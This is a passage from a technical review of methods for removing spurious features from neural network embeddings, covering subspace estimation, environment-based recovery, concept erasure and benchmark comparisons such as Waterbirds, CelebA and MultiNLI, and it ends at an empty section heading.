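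Their synthetic data show why the comparison with the class matters. Each embedding has 20 coordinates, one of which determines the probability of the attribute and another the probability of the class. These two coordinates are correlated. With enough data, a logistic probe finds the attribute coordinate in the first round, but INLP deletes the class coordinate in the next, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. More data makes this deletion more likely, because INLP is more likely to detect that the class coordinate still predicts the attribute. JSE keeps the class coordinate because that coordinate predicts the class better than the attribute. JSE has most trouble with small samples and strong correlations, when chance patterns can decide which two perpendicular directions fit best.

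The comparison can go wrong if one label is easier to predict than the other. For example, a direction that encodes the class may have a lower loss when predicting an easy attribute than when predicting a hard class. To allow for this, Holstege and colleagues include an offset Δ in the test and set it to the difference in loss between the first pair of fitted directions.

They compared JSE with other projection methods on three benchmarks, using training sets in which class and attribute matched in 50% to 90% of examples and test sets in which the two were uncorrelated. RLACE, one of these methods, trains a projection so that a linear adversary cannot predict the attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the training sets with 90% matching examples.

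| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds with no correlation in the training data, all the methods scored between 87% and 88%, so their differences come from how they handle the correlation. The accuracies within groups are consistent with contaminated directions. After LEACE, the classifier recognised 95.4% of waterbirds on land but only 61.1% of landbirds on land. It had become less accurate on a common group than on the rare ones, as happens in the worked example when a projection deletes part of the core direction.

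MultiNLI is the exception. In this version, the spurious attribute is a pair of exclamation marks that the experimenters added to the second sentence. JSE and LEACE had nearly the same average accuracy (79.9% and 79.8%), but JSE was still least accurate on the rare groups, so it had removed too little, while LEACE was least accurate on the common ones. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the two concepts overlap in the embedding, which would undermine the assumption that they occupy perpendicular subspaces.

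In another MultiNLI experiment, they fine-tuned BERT only on sentences without the exclamation marks. This network should have had no spurious feature to remove, so a good method should not have changed its accuracy. JSE left accuracy unchanged, while the other projections lowered it more as the correlation in the data used to fit them increased.

The subspaces may not need to be exactly perpendicular. When Holstege and colleagues set the two synthetic directions 75 degrees apart, JSE removed a little of the class signal and left a little of the attribute, but it still did better than the alternatives.

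### Learning from several environments

Group labels require someone to identify the spurious attribute and record it for every example. Sometimes the data include only each example's source, or environment, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. If the spurious attribute's correlation with the class differs between environments, a method can use that difference to search for the attribute without anyone having identified it beforehand.

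Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, do this in a Gaussian model. The core features have the same distribution within a class in every environment, while the means of the spurious features vary. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, needs class and environment labels and works as follows:

1. Average the embeddings of one class in each environment.
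2. Apply principal component analysis to these averages, which finds the directions along which they differ.
3. Project out those directions.
4. Fit a new head on what remains, using the data from all environments.

The core features contribute the same amount to every average, so any difference between averages must come from spurious features. Wang and colleagues prove that the new head is the best one that uses only core features, given unlimited data and at least d_s + 1 environments, where d_s is the number of spurious dimensions.

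The extra environment is necessary because ISR-Mean uses differences between the environments' averages, and E averages give at most E − 1 independent differences. Suppose an embedding has one core coordinate followed by two spurious ones, and the averages for waterbirds are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) in two environments. Their difference is (0, 2, −2), so ISR-Mean deletes that direction. But the spurious coordinates sum to 2 in both averages, so ISR-Mean keeps the direction (0, 1, 1) as if it were a core feature. A third environment with the average (1, −1, −1) would show that this direction is spurious, because there the sum is −2.

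Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an earlier method that seeks features for which one head is optimal in every environment. It also needs d_s + 1 environments in this model. Its objective is hard to optimise, whereas ISR-Mean needs only averages, an eigenvalue calculation and an ordinary linear classifier.

The later *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of environments needed when there are k classes. Each class provides up to E − 1 differences, so together they can provide k(E − 1), and d_s/k + 1 environments are enough, with d_s/k rounded up. For 20 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 3 environments instead of 21. This reduction depends on different classes revealing different directions. In the parallelogram model every class has the same difference Ds, so extra classes would make the estimate less noisy but not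 reveal any new dimension.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, takes the difference between a class's covariance matrices in two environments. The core features vary equally in both, so they cancel. If the spurious features vary more in one environment, the difference covers all d_s spurious dimensions, so two environments are enough. In synthetic tests with five core and five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean matched the ideal classifier once there were more than five environments, while ISR-Cov matched it with two, provided the spurious variances differed.

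ISR-Cov cannot find the spurious direction if the covariances are equal, as Park and colleagues assume in their error formula. The two theories therefore describe different kinds of data, and experiments on real embeddings give some indication of which assumption fits better.

Wang and colleagues applied ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov to networks already trained with ERM, simple reweighting or GroupDRO, replacing only the head. They treated each value of the spurious attribute as an environment, so the environment and class labels together were equivalent to full group labels. With two environments, ISR-Mean can find only one dimension, which on Waterbirds is the within-class difference between backgrounds. For ISR-Cov, they tuned the number of dimensions. They also shrank the embeddings along the spurious directions instead of removing those directions completely.

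| Benchmark | Training | Original head | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

After ERM, ISR-Cov gained more than ISR-Mean on all three benchmarks. This suggests that the groups' covariances do differ in real embeddings, although some of the advantage may come from removing more than one dimension. The gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

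ISR helped much less when applied after GroupDRO, and ISR-Mean slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. ISR may not be the best use of group labels after ERM, either. Kirichenko and colleagues did better on Waterbirds by refitting the head on balanced groups, though they started from a different network.

ISR can work with fewer labels. When Wang and colleagues kept the environment labels for a random 10% of Waterbirds images, ISR-Mean still raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy to 73.4%. A tenth of the training set contains only about six waterbirds on land, so finding a useful direction evidently does not require many examples of the rarest group. With half of the labels, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%.

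The better algorithm depends on the encoder. On frozen embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, an ordinary linear head had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8%, but ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%.

### Iterative feature matching

ISR-Cov's guarantee assumes that the spurious features have equal variance in all directions, with the amount depending on the environment. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) allow the covariance in each environment to be an arbitrary matrix plus a random one. They then look for projections that make the covariance within each class the same across environments, because core features already meet this condition.

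Matching all the environments in a single step would take a number of them that grows in proportion to the dimension, by a rough count of equations and unknowns. The iterative method divides the environments into small separate sets:

1. Find the largest subspace in which the covariances match across the first set.
2. Project the embeddings into that subspace.
3. Repeat with a fresh set, until only as many dimensions remain as there are core features.
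4. Fit a head on the remaining features.

Some spurious directions match across the first set of environments by coincidence, but few also match across a fresh set. Chen and colleagues prove that each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, d_s, with high probability, so about ten rounds would be enough for 1,000. The total number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the initial d_s, apart from smaller factors. They also prove that IRM can still use spurious features when there are no more than d_s environments. With that few environments, any linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy on every training environment is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means reverse.

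The guarantee assumes unlimited data in each environment and a known number of core dimensions. In a simulation with 3 core and 32 spurious dimensions, 1,000 examples per environment and up to 15 environments, the method had the highest test accuracy of those compared. On handwritten digits with an added row of noise, Chen and colleagues did not use the full algorithm, because matching covariances without class supervision would fail to extract useful features from images. They instead modified CORAL, an existing method that matches means and covariances while training the classifier, to match at several layers, which improved its accuracy. The logarithmic result therefore supports the principle more than it supports applying the algorithm directly to Waterbirds, which has only two environments.

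### Inferring the groups

If nobody has recorded the attribute or the environment, an algorithm can try to infer it from the behaviour of an ordinary network. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) trains a network with ERM, then searches for a split of the training data that leaves the network's head as far from optimal as possible on each part. When the network relies on colour, the split tends to separate examples whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour does not. An example's part and class label together then identify its colour. SCER uses group labels only to compute group means and losses, so it can also run on inferred groups.

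The resulting direction depends on the kind of mistakes in the inferred groups. If the mistakes are random, each inferred group contains a mixture of backgrounds, and the difference between the group means keeps its direction but becomes shorter. With 70% of the labels correct, it keeps 40% of its length when the groups are balanced, but only 9% when 95% of waterbirds are on water, because most of the images labelled "land" then show birds on water. The sampling error does not shrink in proportion, so a strong correlation between bird type and background makes the direction much harder to recover from noisy labels.

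Labelling mistakes that depend on the bird are more harmful because they rotate the estimated direction. Suppose we use ERM's predictions as guesses of the background, as Correct-N-Contrast can. In the worked example at p = 0.95, ERM misclassifies many waterbirds on land, but also waterbirds on water that look unusually like landbirds. The difference in means between the two inferred groups therefore points along (1.14, 2.37) instead of (0, 3). Projecting it out and refitting the head gives a worst-group error of 40%, compared with 62% for ERM and 16% with correct labels.

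### Directions from text

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in the same embedding space, so the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a water background" and "a photo of a land background" can approximate the spurious direction. This requires no labelled images, but someone must know which attribute to name. It also assumes that the direction between two phrases matches the direction between the corresponding images.

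TIE (ICLR 2025) uses such a direction to correct zero-shot classification, in which a model classifies images by comparing them with text prompts, without task-specific training. It shifts each image embedding along the text direction by an amount that depends on the image's attribute. If attribute labels are unavailable, it uses the model's zero-shot guess of the attribute instead.

This translation shifts all the images on water by one vector and all those on land by another. It can bring their means together but, unlike projection, it leaves the random scatter along the spurious direction. In the worked example, with a frozen head of weights (2, 3) and perfect attribute labels, translation lowers worst-group error from 76% to 29%, while projection lowers it to 16% because it also removes the scatter. Translation also moves an image the wrong way if its attribute is guessed incorrectly.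 A waterbird on land that received the shift meant for water would have a 97% chance of misclassification. However, translation preserves the shape of the distribution within each attribute value, which may matter for a model that won't be retrained.

Project-Probe-Aggregate reverses the usual projection to get better guesses of the groups. It removes the directions of the class names, taken from the text encoder, and trains a class classifier on what remains. This classifier has to rely on the spurious features because the most direct class signal is gone, so its mistakes indicate which examples are in the rare groups. The method then trains a head to predict the inferred groups, correcting for group size, and combines the group weights within each class to form the final classifier.

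The worked example shows why removing the class signal first helps. If the text directions match the core direction exactly, removing them leaves only the background coordinate. The biased classifier flags rare examples by misclassifying them, and it now catches 93% of them, compared with 62% for ERM. It also wrongly flags 7% of the common examples, compared with 4%. But its mistakes no longer depend on the bird, so the difference in means within a class points exactly along the background, without the rotation that ERM's predictions cause.

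Text can also help when nobody knows what the spurious attribute is. BEE, the method from *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, looks for the attribute in the weights of a trained head. The head's weights start as the text embeddings of the class names, and the head trains on frozen embeddings of the data. After training, BEE searches for other words whose embeddings align with the weights. In the worked example, a head that starts along (1, 0) ends at (2, 1.89) when p = 0.95, and the new second component points towards "water".

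Unlike methods that learn from mistakes, BEE does not need rare examples on which the network fails, because the background weight is even larger, at (2, 3), when every waterbird is on water. However, the weights alone are not enough to distinguish a spurious concept from a useful one. Training might also move the waterbird weights towards "webbed feet", and we need knowledge from outside the data to decide that this concept belongs to the class while "water" does not.

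## When does suppressing a spurious direction harm the worst group?

Deleting the spurious direction works well in the example with Dc = (2, 0) and Ds = (0, 3) because the two directions are perpendicular. When they are not perpendicular, worst-group accuracy can be lower after deletion than under ERM, even with an exact estimate of the spurious direction.

### Overlap between the core and spurious directions

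Park and colleagues conclude from their error formula that a low worst-group error requires both suppressing the spurious term and enhancing the core term. But one weight vector β determines both terms, so a change that lowers the first may also lower the second. The derivation below starts from their formula and finds the best compromise in the Gaussian model, but it is not in their paper.

With σ = √(βᵀSβ), the formula says

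worst-group error = Φ(−(β·Dc − |β·Ds|) / 2σ)

The best head therefore maximises β·Dc − |β·Ds| among the heads with σ = 1. Since −|β·Ds| is the smallest value of −t(β·Ds) for t between −1 and 1, the problem becomes

max over β of min over t in [−1, 1] of β·(Dc − tDs)

This expression is linear in β and in t, and both range over convex, bounded sets once we allow σ ≤ 1. The minimax theorem then lets us swap the order and maximise over β first. For a fixed t, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a maximum of |Dc − tDs|, where |v| = √(vᵀS⁻¹v) as before, and the head that reaches it is β = S⁻¹(Dc − tDs). Letting m now stand for the smallest of these lengths,

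m = min over t in [−1, 1] of |Dc − tDs|

lowest worst-group error = Φ(−m/2)

The four group means form a parallelogram, and m is the shortest distance, in within-group standard deviations, between the edge joining the two landbird groups and the edge joining the two waterbird groups.

If t could take any value, the length would be smallest at t = DcᵀS⁻¹Ds / DsᵀS⁻¹Ds, where the head satisfies β·Ds = 0. Full removal is therefore optimal exactly when this value lies between −1 and 1:

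|DcᵀS⁻¹Ds| ≤ DsᵀS⁻¹Ds

Otherwise the minimum is at t = 1 or t = −1, and the best head keeps some alignment with the spurious direction.

The condition always holds when |Ds| is at least |Dc|, whatever the angle between them. Under near-total correlation, ERM does worse than chance on the rare groups exactly when |Ds| > |Dc|, so full removal is optimal in those cases. The risk arises when the spurious feature is weaker than the core feature and points in a similar direction.

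Let S be the identity matrix, with Dc = (2, 0) and Ds = (1, 0.3). Then Dc·Ds = 2, which is greater than Ds·Ds = 1.09, so the condition fails.

| Head | β | Error, common groups | Error, rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, near-total correlation | (3, 0.3) | 6.6% | 31.5% |
| Lowest worst-group error | (1, −0.3) | 8.2% | 30.1% |
| Full projection, then refit | (0.3, −1) | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Projection raises the worst-group error by about 7 percentage points and makes the common groups' error rate almost six times as high. The spurious direction contains half of the core signal's first coordinate and little else, so the only head that ignores it can use only the small difference between the two directions. The best head, S⁻¹(Dc − Ds), is the one that best separates the two rare groups. Even that head scores birds on water higher than birds on land.

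A penalty can do better than a projection here because its strength is adjustable. At p = 0.95, adding λ(β·Ds)² to a least-squares loss gives a worst-group error of 31.4% with λ = 0, 30.1% with λ = 2, 33.3% with λ = 10 and 38.0% with λ = 100. In the perpendicular example, a stronger penalty kept lowering the error. With overlap, the strength needs tuning on data that include the rare groups, and tuning can lower the error by at most about one percentage point in this example.

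Removal can still beat ERM when the condition fails. With Ds = (1, 0.9), for example, the condition fails, but full removal gives a worst-group error of 25.2%, compared with 25.1% for the best head and 36.3% for ERM. The overlap can also be negative. With Ds = (−1, 0.3), ERM under near-total correlation has the lowest possible worst-group error, 30.1%, and its worst groups are the common ones.

Joint subspace estimation, which fits perpendicular directions for the class and the attribute, offers some protection. In the example with Ds = (1, 0.3), a squared-error version of its first fit at p = 0.95 leaves a head with a worst-group error of about 31%. This avoids the harm of full projection but gains nothing over ERM. Holstege and colleagues argue that in a high-dimensional embedding, perpendicular parts of the two subspaces may carry most of the information about each label even when the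 full subspaces overlap.

### Removing a feature when examples are scarce

The Gaussian calculation assumes that the core feature is noisy, so removing a second signal lowers the head's accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that removing spurious features can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the answer exactly.

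Khani and Liang study linear regression without noise. Each input has d core features z, the target is y = θ·z, and the spurious feature is s = g·z. The spurious feature adds no information about y, and removing it leaves z intact. But there are fewer training examples than core features, so many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training picks the one with the smallest norm, as gradient descent does in this kind of problem.

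Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training inputs span. A model without s learns the weights Πθ, which are correct in the directions it has seen and zero in all the others. A model with s can fit the same data with a shorter weight vector by giving s the weight

w = θᵀΠg / (1 + gᵀΠg)

Since s is itself a function of z, this model behaves as if its weights on z were

Πθ + w(I − Π)g

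It therefore fills the unseen directions with a multiple of g instead of zeros, which is a better guess if g resembles θ in those directions and a worse one otherwise.

Write u and v for the unseen parts of θ and g, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over a test group. Removing s raises that group's squared error exactly when

w² vᵀΣv < 2w uᵀΣv

θ and g must be related in the same way in the seen and unseen directions, and w must not be too large. Because Σ differs between groups, removing the same direction can help one group and hurt another.

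In one of their examples, θ = (2, 2, 2), g = (1, 2, −2), and the only training input is (1, 0, 0). The model without s learns the weights (2, 0, 0). The model with s has effective weights (2, 2, −2), which match θ on the second feature but have the wrong sign on the third. Removing s therefore raises the squared error from 0 to 4 for a group that varies only in the second feature, and lowers it from 16 to 4 for a group that varies only in the third, assuming unit variance in both cases.

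Removing s can raise the error even when different core features determine s and y, or when the data are balanced so that s and y are independent. With at least four core features, Khani and Liang construct training and test inputs under either condition for which removal raises the error, and others for which it lowers the error. The outcome depends on the distribution of the core features, which cannot be inferred from the relation between s and y.

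They tested the effect in neural networks by supplying the spurious feature as an extra input and then withholding it. On CelebA, the network had 1,000 labelled images and had to detect lipstick, and the extra input recorded whether the person wore earrings. The last column shows results for the self-training remedy described below.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
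|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26. The losses were in the groups where earrings and lipstick go together. The pattern was the same on a dataset of paired digits, where accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% when the two digits matched and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when they did not. These experiments support the paper's claims about average accuracy and unequal effects, but they are not evidence that removal usually harms the worst group.

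Khani and Liang found a clearer case of such harm when they removed one spurious feature and left another in place. A CelebA network that received hair colour and earrings as extra inputs had an accuracy of 37.0% on people wearing only earrings. Without hair colour, this fell to 33.3%. In the linear theory, two spurious features that are positively correlated in the training data both contribute to the fit, so removing one increases the weight on the other. In their two-feature example, the weight rises from 2/3 to 1. Suppressing a background direction could similarly increase a network's reliance on a second, unlabelled cue.

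Removing identity terms from a toxicity classifier's input reduced the largest accuracy gap between toxic comments mentioning different identities from 70.1 to 28.4 points. Accuracy on non-toxic comments containing the word "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. Some of that drop may be due to the labels rather than the classifier, because Khani and Liang found biased annotations in the data.

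Their remedy is self-training on unlabelled examples. A model that uses the spurious feature s labels these examples, and a second model without s trains on these labels together with the true ones. In the linear theory, the second model reproduces the first model's predictions without s as an input, which would also reproduce the first model's group gaps. On CelebA, however, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy while keeping the worst group's gain. On the paired digits, it recovered all of the lost average accuracy, but the minority group lost most of its gain as its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 56.7%.

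More labelled data also reduced the harm from removal on the paired digits, as the theory predicts, because fewer directions remain unseen. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, and the full Waterbirds training set has more images than that. A balanced subset with 56 images per group has only 224 images, so a head refitted on it is much closer to the setting of the theorem.

### Probes that delete the wrong features

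Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) relies on a probe for the spurious attribute, and a probe will use core features that improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use core features even when they cannot improve its accuracy.

The analysis assumes conditions that favour the probe. The embedding has separate coordinates for the core and spurious features, and the spurious coordinates alone predict the attribute perfectly. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

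A clean probe uses only the spurious coordinates. The crucial assumption is that the core features can separate the few examples nearest to its boundary by attribute. When this holds, giving some weight to the core features widens the margin, so the maximum-margin probe is never clean.

Four points are enough to show this. Let the first coordinate describe the bird and the second the background:

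- waterbird on water: (1, 1)
- landbird on land: (−1, −1)
- landbird on water: (−1, 3)
- waterbird on land: (1, −3)

The sign of the second coordinate always identifies the background, so the clean probe (0, 1) is always right, with a margin of 1. The probe (1, 1)/√2 is also always right and has a larger margin, 1.41, so training produces this probe instead. Projecting out its direction moves both common groups to (0, 0), so no head can tell them apart. The rare groups move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2), and a head that used only the bird before the projection now responds to the background as well.

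Kumar and colleagues' theorem on INLP describes the damage in general:

1. If the first probe uses both kinds of feature, the projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo the mixing.
2. If the first probe happens to use only core features, the projection damages those features and leaves the spurious ones intact.
3. Each further projection in a new direction shortens the embeddings, so enough rounds can delete everything.

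To test this on real networks, they trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the spurious attribute, then applied INLP with the head frozen. INLP should have had nothing to remove and left these classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the attribute was the presence of negation words, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation. On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

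Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy falls can still leave a classifier more dependent on the spurious attribute than it was before. In one synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the spurious attribute. When length and label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy first dropped around the seventh projection. At that point, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

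Adversarial removal, which trains an encoder on the main task and to stop a probe from predicting the spurious attribute, has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps the spurious features can give the main classifier a wider margin than an encoder without them, while leaving the probe no more accurate. So one cannot tell from the probe's accuracy whether the removal worked. If class and attribute agree in 80% of examples, the probe can predict the attribute with 80% accuracy from the core features alone.

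They propose measuring the damage on the minority groups instead. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − (minority accuracy of the classifier) / (minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|

If a classifier has 60% minority accuracy and a clean one has 80%, the first classifier scores 0.25. Adversarial training lowered this score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets.

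The theorems assume a frozen encoder, although the experiments do not depend on all of the theorems' assumptions. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways. Joint subspace estimation is evidence against this broad claim, because it uses probes but passed Holstege and colleagues' version of the clean-classifier test, which INLP and other earlier methods failed. Heat maps of one Waterbirds classifier after INLP show that it misclassified a waterbird as a landbird because of the water in the background, which is the reversal that mixed features would produce.

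Comparing group means within a class avoids the failure in the four-point example. Subtracting the mean for landbirds on land from the mean for landbirds on water gives (0, 4), which lies exactly along the background direction.

### What nonlinear layers can recover

Even a correct linear projection removes only what a linear predictor can use. Suppose that, after the projection, one coordinate x has a mean of zero on both backgrounds but a standard deviation of 1 on land and 3 on water. A linear predictor of the background cannot beat a constant guess under any convex loss. But the outputs of two ReLU units, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), add up to |x|, and guessing "water" when |x| exceeds 1.57 and "land" otherwise is right 74% of the time. If the projection is in the middle of a network, later layers can compute |x| and pass information about the background to the head.

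Placing the projection just before a linear head leaves no later layer to recover the removed information. In the Gaussian model, once Ds is removed, the head's score has the same distribution on both backgrounds within a class, so the error rates are also the same. If the groups' covariances differ, the background can still affect the spread of the scores and therefore the error rates.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that, with two classes, a head's predictions cannot reveal an attribute that linear classifiers cannot predict from the embeddings. Each prediction depends only on the sign of a linear score, so if the predictions revealed the attribute, a linear classifier using that score could predict it.

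The proof defines guardedness with classifiers that output only two possible probabilities, which makes guardedness a condition on accuracy. LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy, so even a two-class head can make predictions that reveal the attribute after LEACE.

With more than two classes, even a linear head can recover the attribute. Suppose the embeddings form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. The attribute is positive in the top right and bottom left clusters and negative in the other two, and the clusters are arranged so that a linear classifier cannot predict it. A four-class head with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) assigns each quadrant its own class, so the predicted class reveals the attribute. This is possible because choosing the highest of four linear scores is a nonlinear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such heads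 exist for a family of distributions, but not that ordinary training produces them. The two-class result covers Waterbirds and CelebA, but not MultiNLI with its usual three labels.

Evaluations of newer erasure methods increasingly test for this kind of leakage. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains linear probes within each class and a nonlinear probe on all the edited embeddings. It interprets its gains as better preservation of the task at the same level of linear leakage, and does not claim complete removal.

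### Limits of concept erasure

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also remove the nonlinear information by minimising the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures covariance between nonlinear functions of the embedding and of the attribute. With suitable function classes, this criterion is zero only if the embedding and attribute are independent.

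Earlier kernel methods map the embeddings into a richer space and erase the attribute linearly there, so predictors that are nonlinear in that space can still recover it. Obliviator instead trains a series of encoders. Each one reduces the embeddings' dependence on the attribute, and an intermediate step then makes the task information easier for the next encoder to keep. Akbari and colleagues report that this protects against nonlinear predictors and preserves more task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure. There is still a trade-off between erasure and task performance, but it is milder for more capable language models, whose embeddings separate the concepts better.

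*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for LEOPARD, a method that makes the distributions of embeddings match across attribute values. Deleting a few dimensions can make the attribute much harder to recover, but strong erasure often requires deleting a large subspace. Beyond a certain point, deleting more dimensions erases little more of the attribute and considerably harms task performance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to bound how much of the original information can survive perfect erasure, and derives erasure functions that reach those bounds in its experiments.

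He and colleagues found that linear guardedness overall conflicts with linear guardedness within each class. A version of this conflict applies to any eraser, linear or not, so better algorithms cannot remove it. If class and attribute are associated and the embedding is fully independent of the attribute, then every score that carries information about the class must depend on the attribute within at least one class. Independence within each class is the more relevant goal for worst-group error, since the groups being compared share a class.

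Their analysis also predicts how much a linear classifier loses. Let a be the difference between the share of positive cases among examples with the attribute and the share among those without it. Suppose the scores are normal in every group with equal spread, and the average positive case scores Δ standard deviations above the average negative case with the same attribute value. After population-wide erasure, the AUROC for comparing positives with the attribute and negatives without it is

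Φ((1 − a)Δ/√2)

Without erasure, a score that ignored the attribute would give Φ(Δ/√2). The classifier therefore loses most on the comparisons that follow the association, where it approaches chance as *a* approaches 1.

For collapsed lungs and chest tubes, a is about 0.77. Before erasure, the AUROC for comparing untreated collapsed lungs with normal images was 0.886. From this, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.61 for treated collapsed lungs after erasure. The measured value fell from 0.949 to 0.614. Across the 85 CelebA pairs, a more detailed version of the prediction that uses only measurements from before erasure explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this part of the loss. Someone considering a projection can therefore estimate in advance how much it will harm a linear head.

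Projection harms nonlinear classifiers much less than linear ones. On the X-rays, LEACE lowered a small neural network's AUROC for collapsed lungs by only 0.021, about an eighth of the linear classifier's loss. The network could still recover core information that the projection had hidden from a linear head, but it could also still recover the spurious attribute. SPLICE only partly remedies the linear head's loss, because refitting the head without regularisation gives the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE.

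Erasing the attribute within each class avoids the forced loss, but the estimated direction depends on the rarest group. In the X-ray data, that group was about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Within-class erasure can also delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. On the CelebA pairs with the weakest association, He and colleagues found that it did very slightly more damage than LEACE, and its average advantage across all 85 pairs was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

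## How large are the gains on benchmarks?

In the Gaussian example with perpendicular core and spurious directions, a penalty on spurious alignment would add nothing to GroupDRO if data were unlimited. But real training sets are small and the encoder changes during training, so it takes experiments to find out whether the penalty helps. Park and colleagues, who presented SCER at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested it on all six benchmarks introduced at the start. SCER minimises

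GroupDRO loss + λ_spur × spurious alignment − λ_core × core alignment

and is the same as GroupDRO when both weights are zero. (As printed, each alignment is an average over the classes' weight vectors, so it vanishes if two classes have opposite weights.)

### SCER's scores

Park and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image benchmarks and BERT on the text benchmarks. For each method, they searched at random over settings such as the learning rate and batch size, kept the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy, and trained three times with different random seeds. For SCER, the search included λ_spur and λ_core, each between 0 and 1. They also used worst-group accuracy to choose which checkpoint (saved state of the network) to keep from each run. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation data, so even ERM benefited from those labels.

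Park and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves on ColorMNIST. For the other benchmarks, they took most of those methods' scores from an earlier comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) or from the papers that introduced the methods.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for SCER, GroupDRO and the best of the other methods, including those that Park and colleagues list only in their appendix. Three of these methods have not come up yet. PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the remaining data. MMD makes the distributions of embeddings similar across values of the spurious attribute. Reweighting gives rarer classes more weight in the loss.

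| Benchmark | SCER | GroupDRO | Best other method | SCER's lead over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.2% | 78.6% | Last-layer retraining, 91.0% | 0.2 |
| CelebA | 91.4% | 89.0% | ElRep with GroupDRO, 91.4% | 0.0 |
| MetaShift | 86.7% | 85.6% | MMD, 85.9% | 0.8 |
| CivilComments, eight identities | 74.0% | 70.6% | LISA, 73.7% | 0.3 |
| MultiNLI | 76.8% | 76.0% | LISA, 73.3% | 0.8 |
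| ColorMNIST, 80% correlation | 73.6% | 73.1% | Reweighting, 73.4% | 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST, 90% correlation | 73.0% | 72.7% | LISA, 72.9% | 0.1 |
| ColorMNIST, 95% correlation | 72.8% | 70.7% | LISA, 71.4% | 1.4 |
| ColorMNIST, 99% correlation | 56.0% | 38.7% | PDE, 47.5% | 8.5 |
| ColorMNIST, one group missing | 59.6% | 44.1% | Resampling, 16.3% | 15.5 |

SCER has the highest or joint highest score in every row, but its lead is below one point in seven of the ten. Leads that small are hard to distinguish from chance. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land. If they are the worst group, 0.2 points is about one bird, and an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of 1.1 points. Park and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.2 points for SCER and 0.3 for last-layer retraining, but these measure only variation between training runs. Comparing two methods on the same images removes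 some, but not all, of the sampling error.

Label noise in ColorMNIST limits accuracy to 75%. At 80% and 90% correlation, GroupDRO was already within about two points of that limit, so there was little room for improvement.

SCER adds little computation. A training step took 0.099 seconds, 8% longer than with GroupDRO and 51% longer than with ERM. These figures exclude the time needed to tune two extra weights.

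### How much does the baseline matter?

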